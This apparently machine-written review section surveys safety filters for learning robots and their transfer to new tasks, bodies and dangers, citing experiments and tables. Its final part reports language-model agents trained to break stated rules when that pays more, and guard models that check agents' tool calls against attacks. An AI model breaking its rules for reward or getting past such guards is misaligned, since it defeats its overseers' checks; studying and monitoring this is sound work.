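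Filtering the environment without a penalty is a reasonable start for putting an existing filter around a new learner, because it doesn't require changing the learning algorithm or tuning a penalty weight.

### Adding the filter only at the end

A 2026 experiment with competing robots suggests that it is a bad idea to train the policy in a simulator without a filter and add the filter afterwards, although doing so would avoid all these complications.

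In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two four-legged robots race to reach each other's touchdown line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained both robots' task policies behind that filter and kept it on during the matches.

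In a game, the quality of a policy depends on the opponent, so the researchers looked at exploitability, the gap between the result that perfect play guarantees and the policy's result against its worst possible opponent. They proved a two-player version of the separation theorem. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game. As before, the proof relies on the fact that the filter would have passed any better safe policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to break the rules.

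The comparison policies were trained without a filter, using four standard safe learning methods. Wu and colleagues tested each policy as trained, and again with the new filter added for the matches. The table gives their simulated win rates in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends. The policies trained behind the filter won 76.5% of matches in the symmetric game and 77.5% in the other version.

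| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter made the other policies up to 22 percentage points safer, and some became about as safe as the policy trained with it. But they hardly won more often, and in attack and defence three of the four won much less. These policies had never been corrected during training, and they kept proposing unsafe moves that the filter had to interrupt.

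The strongest opponent in the symmetric tournament beat the policy trained behind the filter by a net 11% of games, compared with 54% to 75% for the other policies. All the opponents were policies from the same tournament, so an opponent trained specifically to find the policy's weaknesses might do better. The robot trained with the learned filter still committed at least one violation in about 10% of the symmetric games.

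A worst-case bound on the loss from adding a filter exists, but it gives little reassurance. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) proves that the filter can lower the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This bound has the same form as CPO's guarantee for its safety budget. Here ε is the largest advantage of any action, and δ is the largest KL divergence between the original and the filtered policy in any state. If the filter masks unsafe actions and the policy puts half its probability on them in some state, δ is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and with γ = 0.99 the permitted loss is about 11,700 times ε. For projection with normally distributed proposals, δ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, because projection gives the boundary action a positive probability where the original policy gave it none.

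### A filter that learns alongside the policy

All the filters described so far in this section were finished before the task policy started learning. FAITH trains its filter and task policy at the same time, but with separate objectives.

Its safety critic estimates the worst harm that will occur after an action if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Harm above zero means a violation. The filter is a network that adds a correction to the proposal, and its training minimises

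$$\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ Q_h(x,\tilde a) + \delta\big)$$

Here Q_h is the critic's estimate, δ is a small margin, and λ is a weight that grows during training. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second makes the corrected action safe. If no action is safe, the second term still favours the least harmful one, so the filter doesn't need a separate recovery policy.

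The task policy learns with PPO from the task reward alone. As in the instinct methods, PPO uses the probabilities of the actions the policy proposes. The filter stays fixed during each policy update, so the policy's environment is stable for at least that long. The critic and filter also learn from a large store of earlier experience, so they still have examples of danger after the policy has learned to avoid it.

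In simulation, Zhang and colleagues used FAITH to keep a humanoid robot with 29 joints out of an area reserved for people. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of trials, compared with 80% without a filter, and kept 97% of its unfiltered return. When the researchers pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85% of trials with FAITH and 22% without a filter, but FAITH reduced the return by about a third because the robot often gave up its balance to fall away from the area. A simpler filter was nearly as safe in that test, at 84.5%, and kept a higher return. The researchers also demonstrated both reactions to a push on a real robot, but did not measure success rates.

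The most relevant tests for a frozen module used the point on a line and a car driving in a circle. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy behind it. Separately, they trained a policy without exposing it to the filter's corrections.

| Training | Point: return | Point: safe episodes | Car: return | Car: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy together | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
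| New policy behind the frozen filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy trained without corrections | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |

Freezing the filter barely reduced performance, whereas a policy that hadn't adapted to the filter lost half its return in the car task. This agrees with the results from the touchdown game and suggests that most of the benefit comes from the policy adapting to the filter, and little from the filter adapting to the policy. The evidence is limited to two small problems with three training runs each, and the new policy learned the same task as the old one.

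### Removing the filter

A policy that has adapted to a filter may be dangerous without it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots with SAC behind a filter that prevented collisions. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

Action aliasing explains part of this. If the limit is 0.5 and the task rewards speed, every proposal of 0.5 or more earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor 0.5 over 0.9. The policy may end up at 0.9, which is harmless only while the filter is on. The critic has also learned no penalty for driving at an obstacle, because the robots never hit one during training. The filter kept them out of near-collisions too, so the policy hasn't learned to get out of them. Grbic and Risi's evolved policy likewise had more violations once they turned off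 its instinct network.

Penalising corrections makes a policy less dependent on its filter. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, the filter corrected the TD3 policy 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest penalty. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated the corrections, but the average return dropped from −16.1 to −23.1.

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to do without the filter after training because it has to consider every pair of robots, which took 16.9 milliseconds per step for a team of 20, a third of the time available. They therefore transfer the filter's behaviour to the policy. The policy learns only from executed actions, so it is never rewarded for an unsafe proposal that the filter corrected. The algorithm also trains the policy to imitate what the filter would do when robots are about to collide. It generates these states artificially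 and computes the filter's response, so no robot has to enter them.

The resulting policies, which used only local sensors, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without a filter. Policies that received the whole scene as input collided in up to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. A policy trained in a team of three also worked in larger teams, with no collisions in teams of up to eight robots.

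Gadipudi and colleagues proved that small imitation errors don't add up over time, for robots whose action directly sets their velocity. Let h be the robot's distance from its safety margin. The filter allows it to approach the margin at a speed of at most αh, so it has to slow down as it gets closer. If the policy never exceeds the permitted speed by more than ν, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

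at all times. With α = 2 per second and an error of at most 0.04 metres per second, the robot can go at most 2 cm past its margin, however long it drives. If the margin is 5 cm, it never reaches the obstacle. The bound is only as good as the limit on the error, which has to hold in every state that the robot visits.

The policy now stores its safety knowledge in the same weights it uses for its task. If it later learns a new task without the filter, those weights will change, and it can lose its safe behavior as an ordinary policy can. An agent that keeps learning would therefore have to keep the filter on during training, or at least switch it back on whenever learning resumes.

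## What happens when the task, the body or the danger changes

If an agent must keep its filter on whenever it learns, the filter will eventually have to work on a task its designers didn't plan for. The protection from a frozen module depends on three things staying the same as in training: which states are forbidden, what effects actions have, and how hazards look to the module's sensors.

People use "new task" for four different changes, which put different assumptions at risk.

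| Change | Example on the platform | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The target moves | None |
| Layout | The drop is now on the left | Same forbidden states, if the module relies on map coordinates |
| Body or dynamics | A wheel wears down, or the floor gets wet | Same effects of actions |
| Danger | The robot must now also avoid wet paint | Same forbidden states, and usually the same appearance |

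A module that relies on distance sensors still works in a new layout, as long as the drop produces the same readings. A perfect filter stays perfect when the goal changes, because the conditions for Oh and colleagues' theorem involve failures and dynamics but not the reward. Changes to the body or the danger break those conditions unless the filter can take those changes into account.

### A new goal also means a new policy

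Changing only the goal is the easiest case, but it still adds a fifth source of error. The policy learning the new task visits states that were absent from the safety module's training data.

Suppose a safety module misjudges 1% of the situations its training policy encountered and 10% of all others. If a new policy spends 30% of its time in those other situations, the module's error rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, even though the platform, the robot and the drop haven't changed. The real effect can be much larger. When Grbic and Risi paired their evolved instinct with a random policy, violations rose from 0.05 to 33.4. Their 2021 instinct network still prevented most violations when new policies learned the Buttons and Push tasks.

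A learning policy can enter unfamiliar states by accident or because training leads it there. If the module mistakenly allows an action that earns more reward, training makes the agent take that action more often, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner. An error rate measured on randomly chosen new states can therefore underestimate how often the module will err as the agent keeps learning.

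### New layouts

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, examined how the number of training layouts affects safety. Each layout was a 5 × 5 grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal, and only their arrangement differed between training and test. In the harder version, the agent saw only a 3 × 3 patch at first and uncovered the rest of the map by moving.

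They trained deep Q-networks for a million episodes on up to 1,000 layouts and recorded which actions led into the lava. They then trained a classifier, called a blocker, on these records. In a new layout, the blocker rejected any action it rated more than 50% likely to be catastrophic, and the agent tried its next-best action. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

Without a blocker, agents that had performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts still sometimes moved into the lava on new ones, even though they had met lava many times in training and it looked the same as before. The rates were low, and the chart of nine-run averages for the harder version only goes up to 9%.

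The blocker made catastrophes less common but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker also reached the goal less often than agents without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms, which ended some episodes early. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained Q-networks also reduced catastrophes.

Neither method suits dangers that take time to unfold. The blocker learns to recognise the action just before a catastrophe, which is too late if an earlier action has made the catastrophe unavoidable. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change course in the air. OATML (2019), the research group's own account of the work, reports that averaging five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. The group suspects that the average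 switched between the agents' plans from one step to the next. After training on 10 levels, disagreement between the agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but it helped less when predicting over ten steps or after training on 200 levels.

Later safety critics estimate long-term risk, so they can in principle reject the jump itself. But they still depend on familiar scenes. Shithil and Liu found that a critic became much less accurate when the camera angle and block positions changed.

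### New bodies

On the grid, moving left had the same effect in every layout. This does not hold across robot arms, because the same hand movement can swing the elbow in a different direction on a different arm. MESA dealt with changed bodies by retraining its critic on data from each one. A filter can instead stay frozen and receive a description of the body as an input.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, built such a filter for robots with two arms. It works in five steps:

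1. A frozen, pretrained network called HoloBrain-0 converts the camera images into a list of scene patches with 3D positions. It also converts the robot's pose into a list of vectors, one for each moving part, or link.
2. The filter adds further information to each link's vector, including its velocity and its position relative to the base of the arm, measured as a fraction of the arm's reach.
3. Attention layers combine each link's vector with information about the scene, taking into account the distance and direction from the link to each patch.
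4. A safety critic gives each link a score for the proposed action and combines the scores into one value.
5. If that value is below zero, a second policy takes over and outputs a small change of angle for every arm joint.

All links share the same network weights, so the filter can process an arm with any number of joints. The critic is trained to estimate how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it acts as safely as possible after the proposed action. A negative estimate means the robot and the obstacle would overlap. Training discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step of 0.04 seconds, so collisions more than about a second away hardly affect the estimate.

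The combined value is a soft minimum of the link scores Qᵢ:

$$Q = -T \ln \sum_i e^{-Q_i/T}, \qquad T = 0.4$$

Two links with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give a combined value of about 0.05, so the link in more danger has the most influence. But the sum also grows with the number of links. If every link on both robots has the same score, a robot with 16 links gets a value 0.05 lower than a robot with 14, so the filter is slightly more cautious with the 16-link robot for no physical reason.

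Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation with five robots and five tasks, such as stacking two blocks or putting bread in a basket, giving 25 robot-task pairs. They put a drinks carton in the robot's way, and the planner that proposed the actions did not account for it. They trained five filters, each on a different set of four robots, and tested every filter on all five robots with 50 episodes per pair. Their collision rate (CR) is the percentage of episodes in which the robot, or an object it was holding, touched the carton.

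The table gives the collision rate followed by the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task, averaged over the five tasks.

| Robot | No filter | Robot included in training | Robot held out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% / 26.8% | 29.3% / 22.6% | 56.0% / 29.2% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% / 40.4% | 57.1% / 28.0% | 60.4% / 45.2% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% / 32.8% | 42.5% / 27.9% | 40.0% / 30.0% |
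| UR5-WSG | 61.2% / 37.2% | 56.9% / 37.6% | 48.4% / 38.8% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% / 24.0% | 13.3% / 2.2% | 44.4% / 4.0% |
| Average | 64.1% / 32.2% | 39.8% / 23.7% | 49.8% / 29.4% |

The filter lowered the collision rate in 21 of the 25 pairs when the robot had been part of training, and in 19 of 25 when it had not. On held-out robots, it intervened on 9.2% of steps on average. The reduction in collisions on these robots was about three fifths as large as on robots included in training, which is encouraging. But the robots still hit the carton in half of all episodes.

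Piper is the exception. Its collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0% (129 to 140 of 250 episodes) with the filter that had not trained on it. The rate went up in three tasks, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. The eleven-episode increase could be due to chance, but the loss of protection is clearer, because filters that had trained on Piper lowered the rate to 29.3%. The paper doesn't explain why Piper differs.

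Aloha-AgileX had the lowest collision rate in the table, 13.3%, but it rarely completed a task. In four of the five tasks it did not succeed once in 200 episodes. The filter can lower the collision rate by keeping the robot away from its work.

Franka-Panda has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six, so holding it out is the most demanding test of the design. The filter lowered its collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%, while a version without the distance and direction information in its attention layers raised it to 79.2%. Averaged over all the held-out robots, however, three simplified versions had collision rates between 49.7% and 53.4%, close to the full filter's 49.8%. The distance and direction information therefore seems to matter for an unusual arm, but the evidence comes largely from one robot.

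Training on more robots helped a little. Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the other four, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four robots and tested on the fifth. The standard deviation between filters was about 8 points in both groups.

The held-out robots were new to the filter, but HoloBrain-0's training data may have included data from them. The filter also received an accurate description of each new robot's links and joints. That description doesn't change when a joint loses power, so this design would probably still misjudge damaged robots like those in the MESA experiments.

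### Showing the filter what to avoid

When the danger changes, a frozen module may go on preventing something that no longer matters while failing to prevent the new danger. Making the module more cautious doesn't help. One remedy is to train it on many possible constraints and specify the current one at run time.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in a certain part of a table. The filter then steers the robot away from states that resemble the image. The filter trains inside a world model, and any image in that model's dataset can serve as the forbidden outcome during training.

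The filter has to measure resemblance in a way that is relevant to safety. A small network, the projector, turns the encoded image and the encoded current state into vectors z̃_c and z̃. The current state counts as forbidden if

$$-\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c) \le \delta$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. With δ = −0.8, every state with a similarity of at least 0.8 is forbidden.

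To choose δ, the researchers collect pairs of images that a person would regard as showing the same outcome and compute −sim for each pair. With 99 pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, δ is the 90th smallest value. A new image of the forbidden outcome then has at least a 90% chance of falling within this limit, provided it comes from the same distribution as the calibration pairs. A designer can change the safety margin in this way without retraining the filter. The guarantee covers the recognition of forbidden states, but not the filter's predictions of whether the robot will end up in one.

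On a simulated car that had to avoid a circular area, the filter's balanced accuracy was 0.94 over 50 different constraint images. A filter trained for one fixed area scored 0.97 on that area, so the flexible filter was only slightly less accurate. Without the projector, balanced accuracy dropped to 0.76.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, comparing it with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region. When the image showed objects between two of those regions, only their filter detected the danger.

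The projector limits which dangers an image can express. For the sweeping task, the researchers trained it on the positions of objects, using 300 labelled trajectories. An image of a broken glass would therefore specify where the glass must not be, but not that it must not break. A single still image also can't express a rule about speed or duration, such as the one for the water tank's valve. The method assumes that the world model's training data included the constraint image, so new constraints can only rule out familiar outcomes.

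### Describing the danger in words

The CrossSafe researchers had earlier tried text instead of pictures. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), a simulated robot arm receives an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model encodes the camera images, the arm's pose and the instruction together. The safety critic uses this encoding, so it can accept an action under one instruction and reject it under another.

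A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding everything, so the researchers checked whether it distinguished the named object from others. They placed two objects in each scene, named one of them, and had the controller drive the arm towards each in separate runs. They repeated this test while the arm moved a block and while it wiped a table, first with objects from training and then with new ones.

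| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new | 56% | 70% |

The instruction clearly made a difference with familiar objects. With new objects in the block task, the gap between the columns shrank from 48 points to 8, so the filter barely distinguished the forbidden object from the permitted one. In the wiping task, the gap started small and shrank less. The filter allowed more contact with both objects there, which suggests that it simply intervened less.

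In another task, the instruction named the coloured block that the arm should grasp next. Without a filter, the controller always reached for the wrong one. With the filter, the arm grasped three blocks in the right order in 80% of episodes, and in 82% when two of the colours were new. With four blocks, new colours reduced the success rate from 64% to 44%. Some failures occurred because the filter's corrections moved the arm out of the camera's view, so the critic no longer had complete information about the arm's position.

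The filter made the arm much worse at its tasks. When the arm moved a block past obstacles from training, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In the wiping task, the filter reduced the share of dirt cleaned from 62% to 6%, and the arm still hit an obstacle in 72% of episodes.

The filter also handles a narrower range of instructions than it appears to. Tabbara and colleagues trained it on two types of constraint, avoiding an object and approaching one. "Don't spill the water" is neither, and training a filter for it would require a way to label spills, which distances between objects can't provide. The researchers tested eleven vision-language models as a source of labels for disturbed objects. The most accurate model overall recognised 95% of the harmless scenes but only 56% of the failures, so a filter trained on its labels would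 treat many accidents as acceptable.

### Agents that use language models

Tasks also change for software agents built on language models, but the changes are to tools, permissions and rules rather than to robot arms and floors. One approach trains safety into the policy itself instead of using a separate module.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted approach. One version learned from the task reward alone. The other also lost a point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. Both trained only on repairing software and publishing evidence that it worked. Shen then tested them on 32 tasks of a different kind, which involved allocating limited resources.

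When policies trained on publishing tasks were tested on resource tasks, the one trained without the penalty committed profitable violations in 28 of 62 runs (45.2%), compared with 17 of 62 (27.4%) for the one trained with it. A violation counted as profitable only if the run earned more than any rule-abiding run could. The policy trained with the penalty had no violations in 48 runs on its own training task, so only part of its caution carried over. Transfer from resource tasks to publishing tasks worked better. On 32 publishing tasks whose rules changed along the way, the policy trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% without the penalty.

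Later training could erase this caution, and no separate module checks the agent's actions. On one resource task in Shen's results, training on the task reward alone raised the share of runs with profitable violations from 12.5% to 70.8%.

A guard model is a separate network that checks the agent's actions. The guard in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call before the agent executes it. On two benchmarks of attacks on agents, it reduced the attacks' success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' performance on legitimate work fell by 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues included harmless uses of similar tools in the training data so that the guard would not judge an action by the tool alone.

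In the one relevant comparison, false alarms were more common with unfamiliar tools. ATBench is a collection of recorded agent runs that use none of the tools the guard in *AgentDoG* (2026) was trained on. When Zheng and colleagues tested a version of that guard on ATBench, it classified 61.9% of the runs correctly. Its accuracy and F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed dangers, imply that it flagged more than 60% of the safe runs. StepGuard classified 71.2% correctly, but its training data imitated ATBench's mix of tools and risks, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the false alarms were caused by the new tools.

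The format of the input can also affect how well a guard works. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that every public guard they tested was badly calibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and trained a small guard to treat all versions of a case alike. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, its F1 score averaged 45 points higher than that of the guard they started from.

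Neither StepGuard nor UniGuard was meta-trained. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their guard on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning, while Pham and colleagues used supervised training with the rewritten cases.
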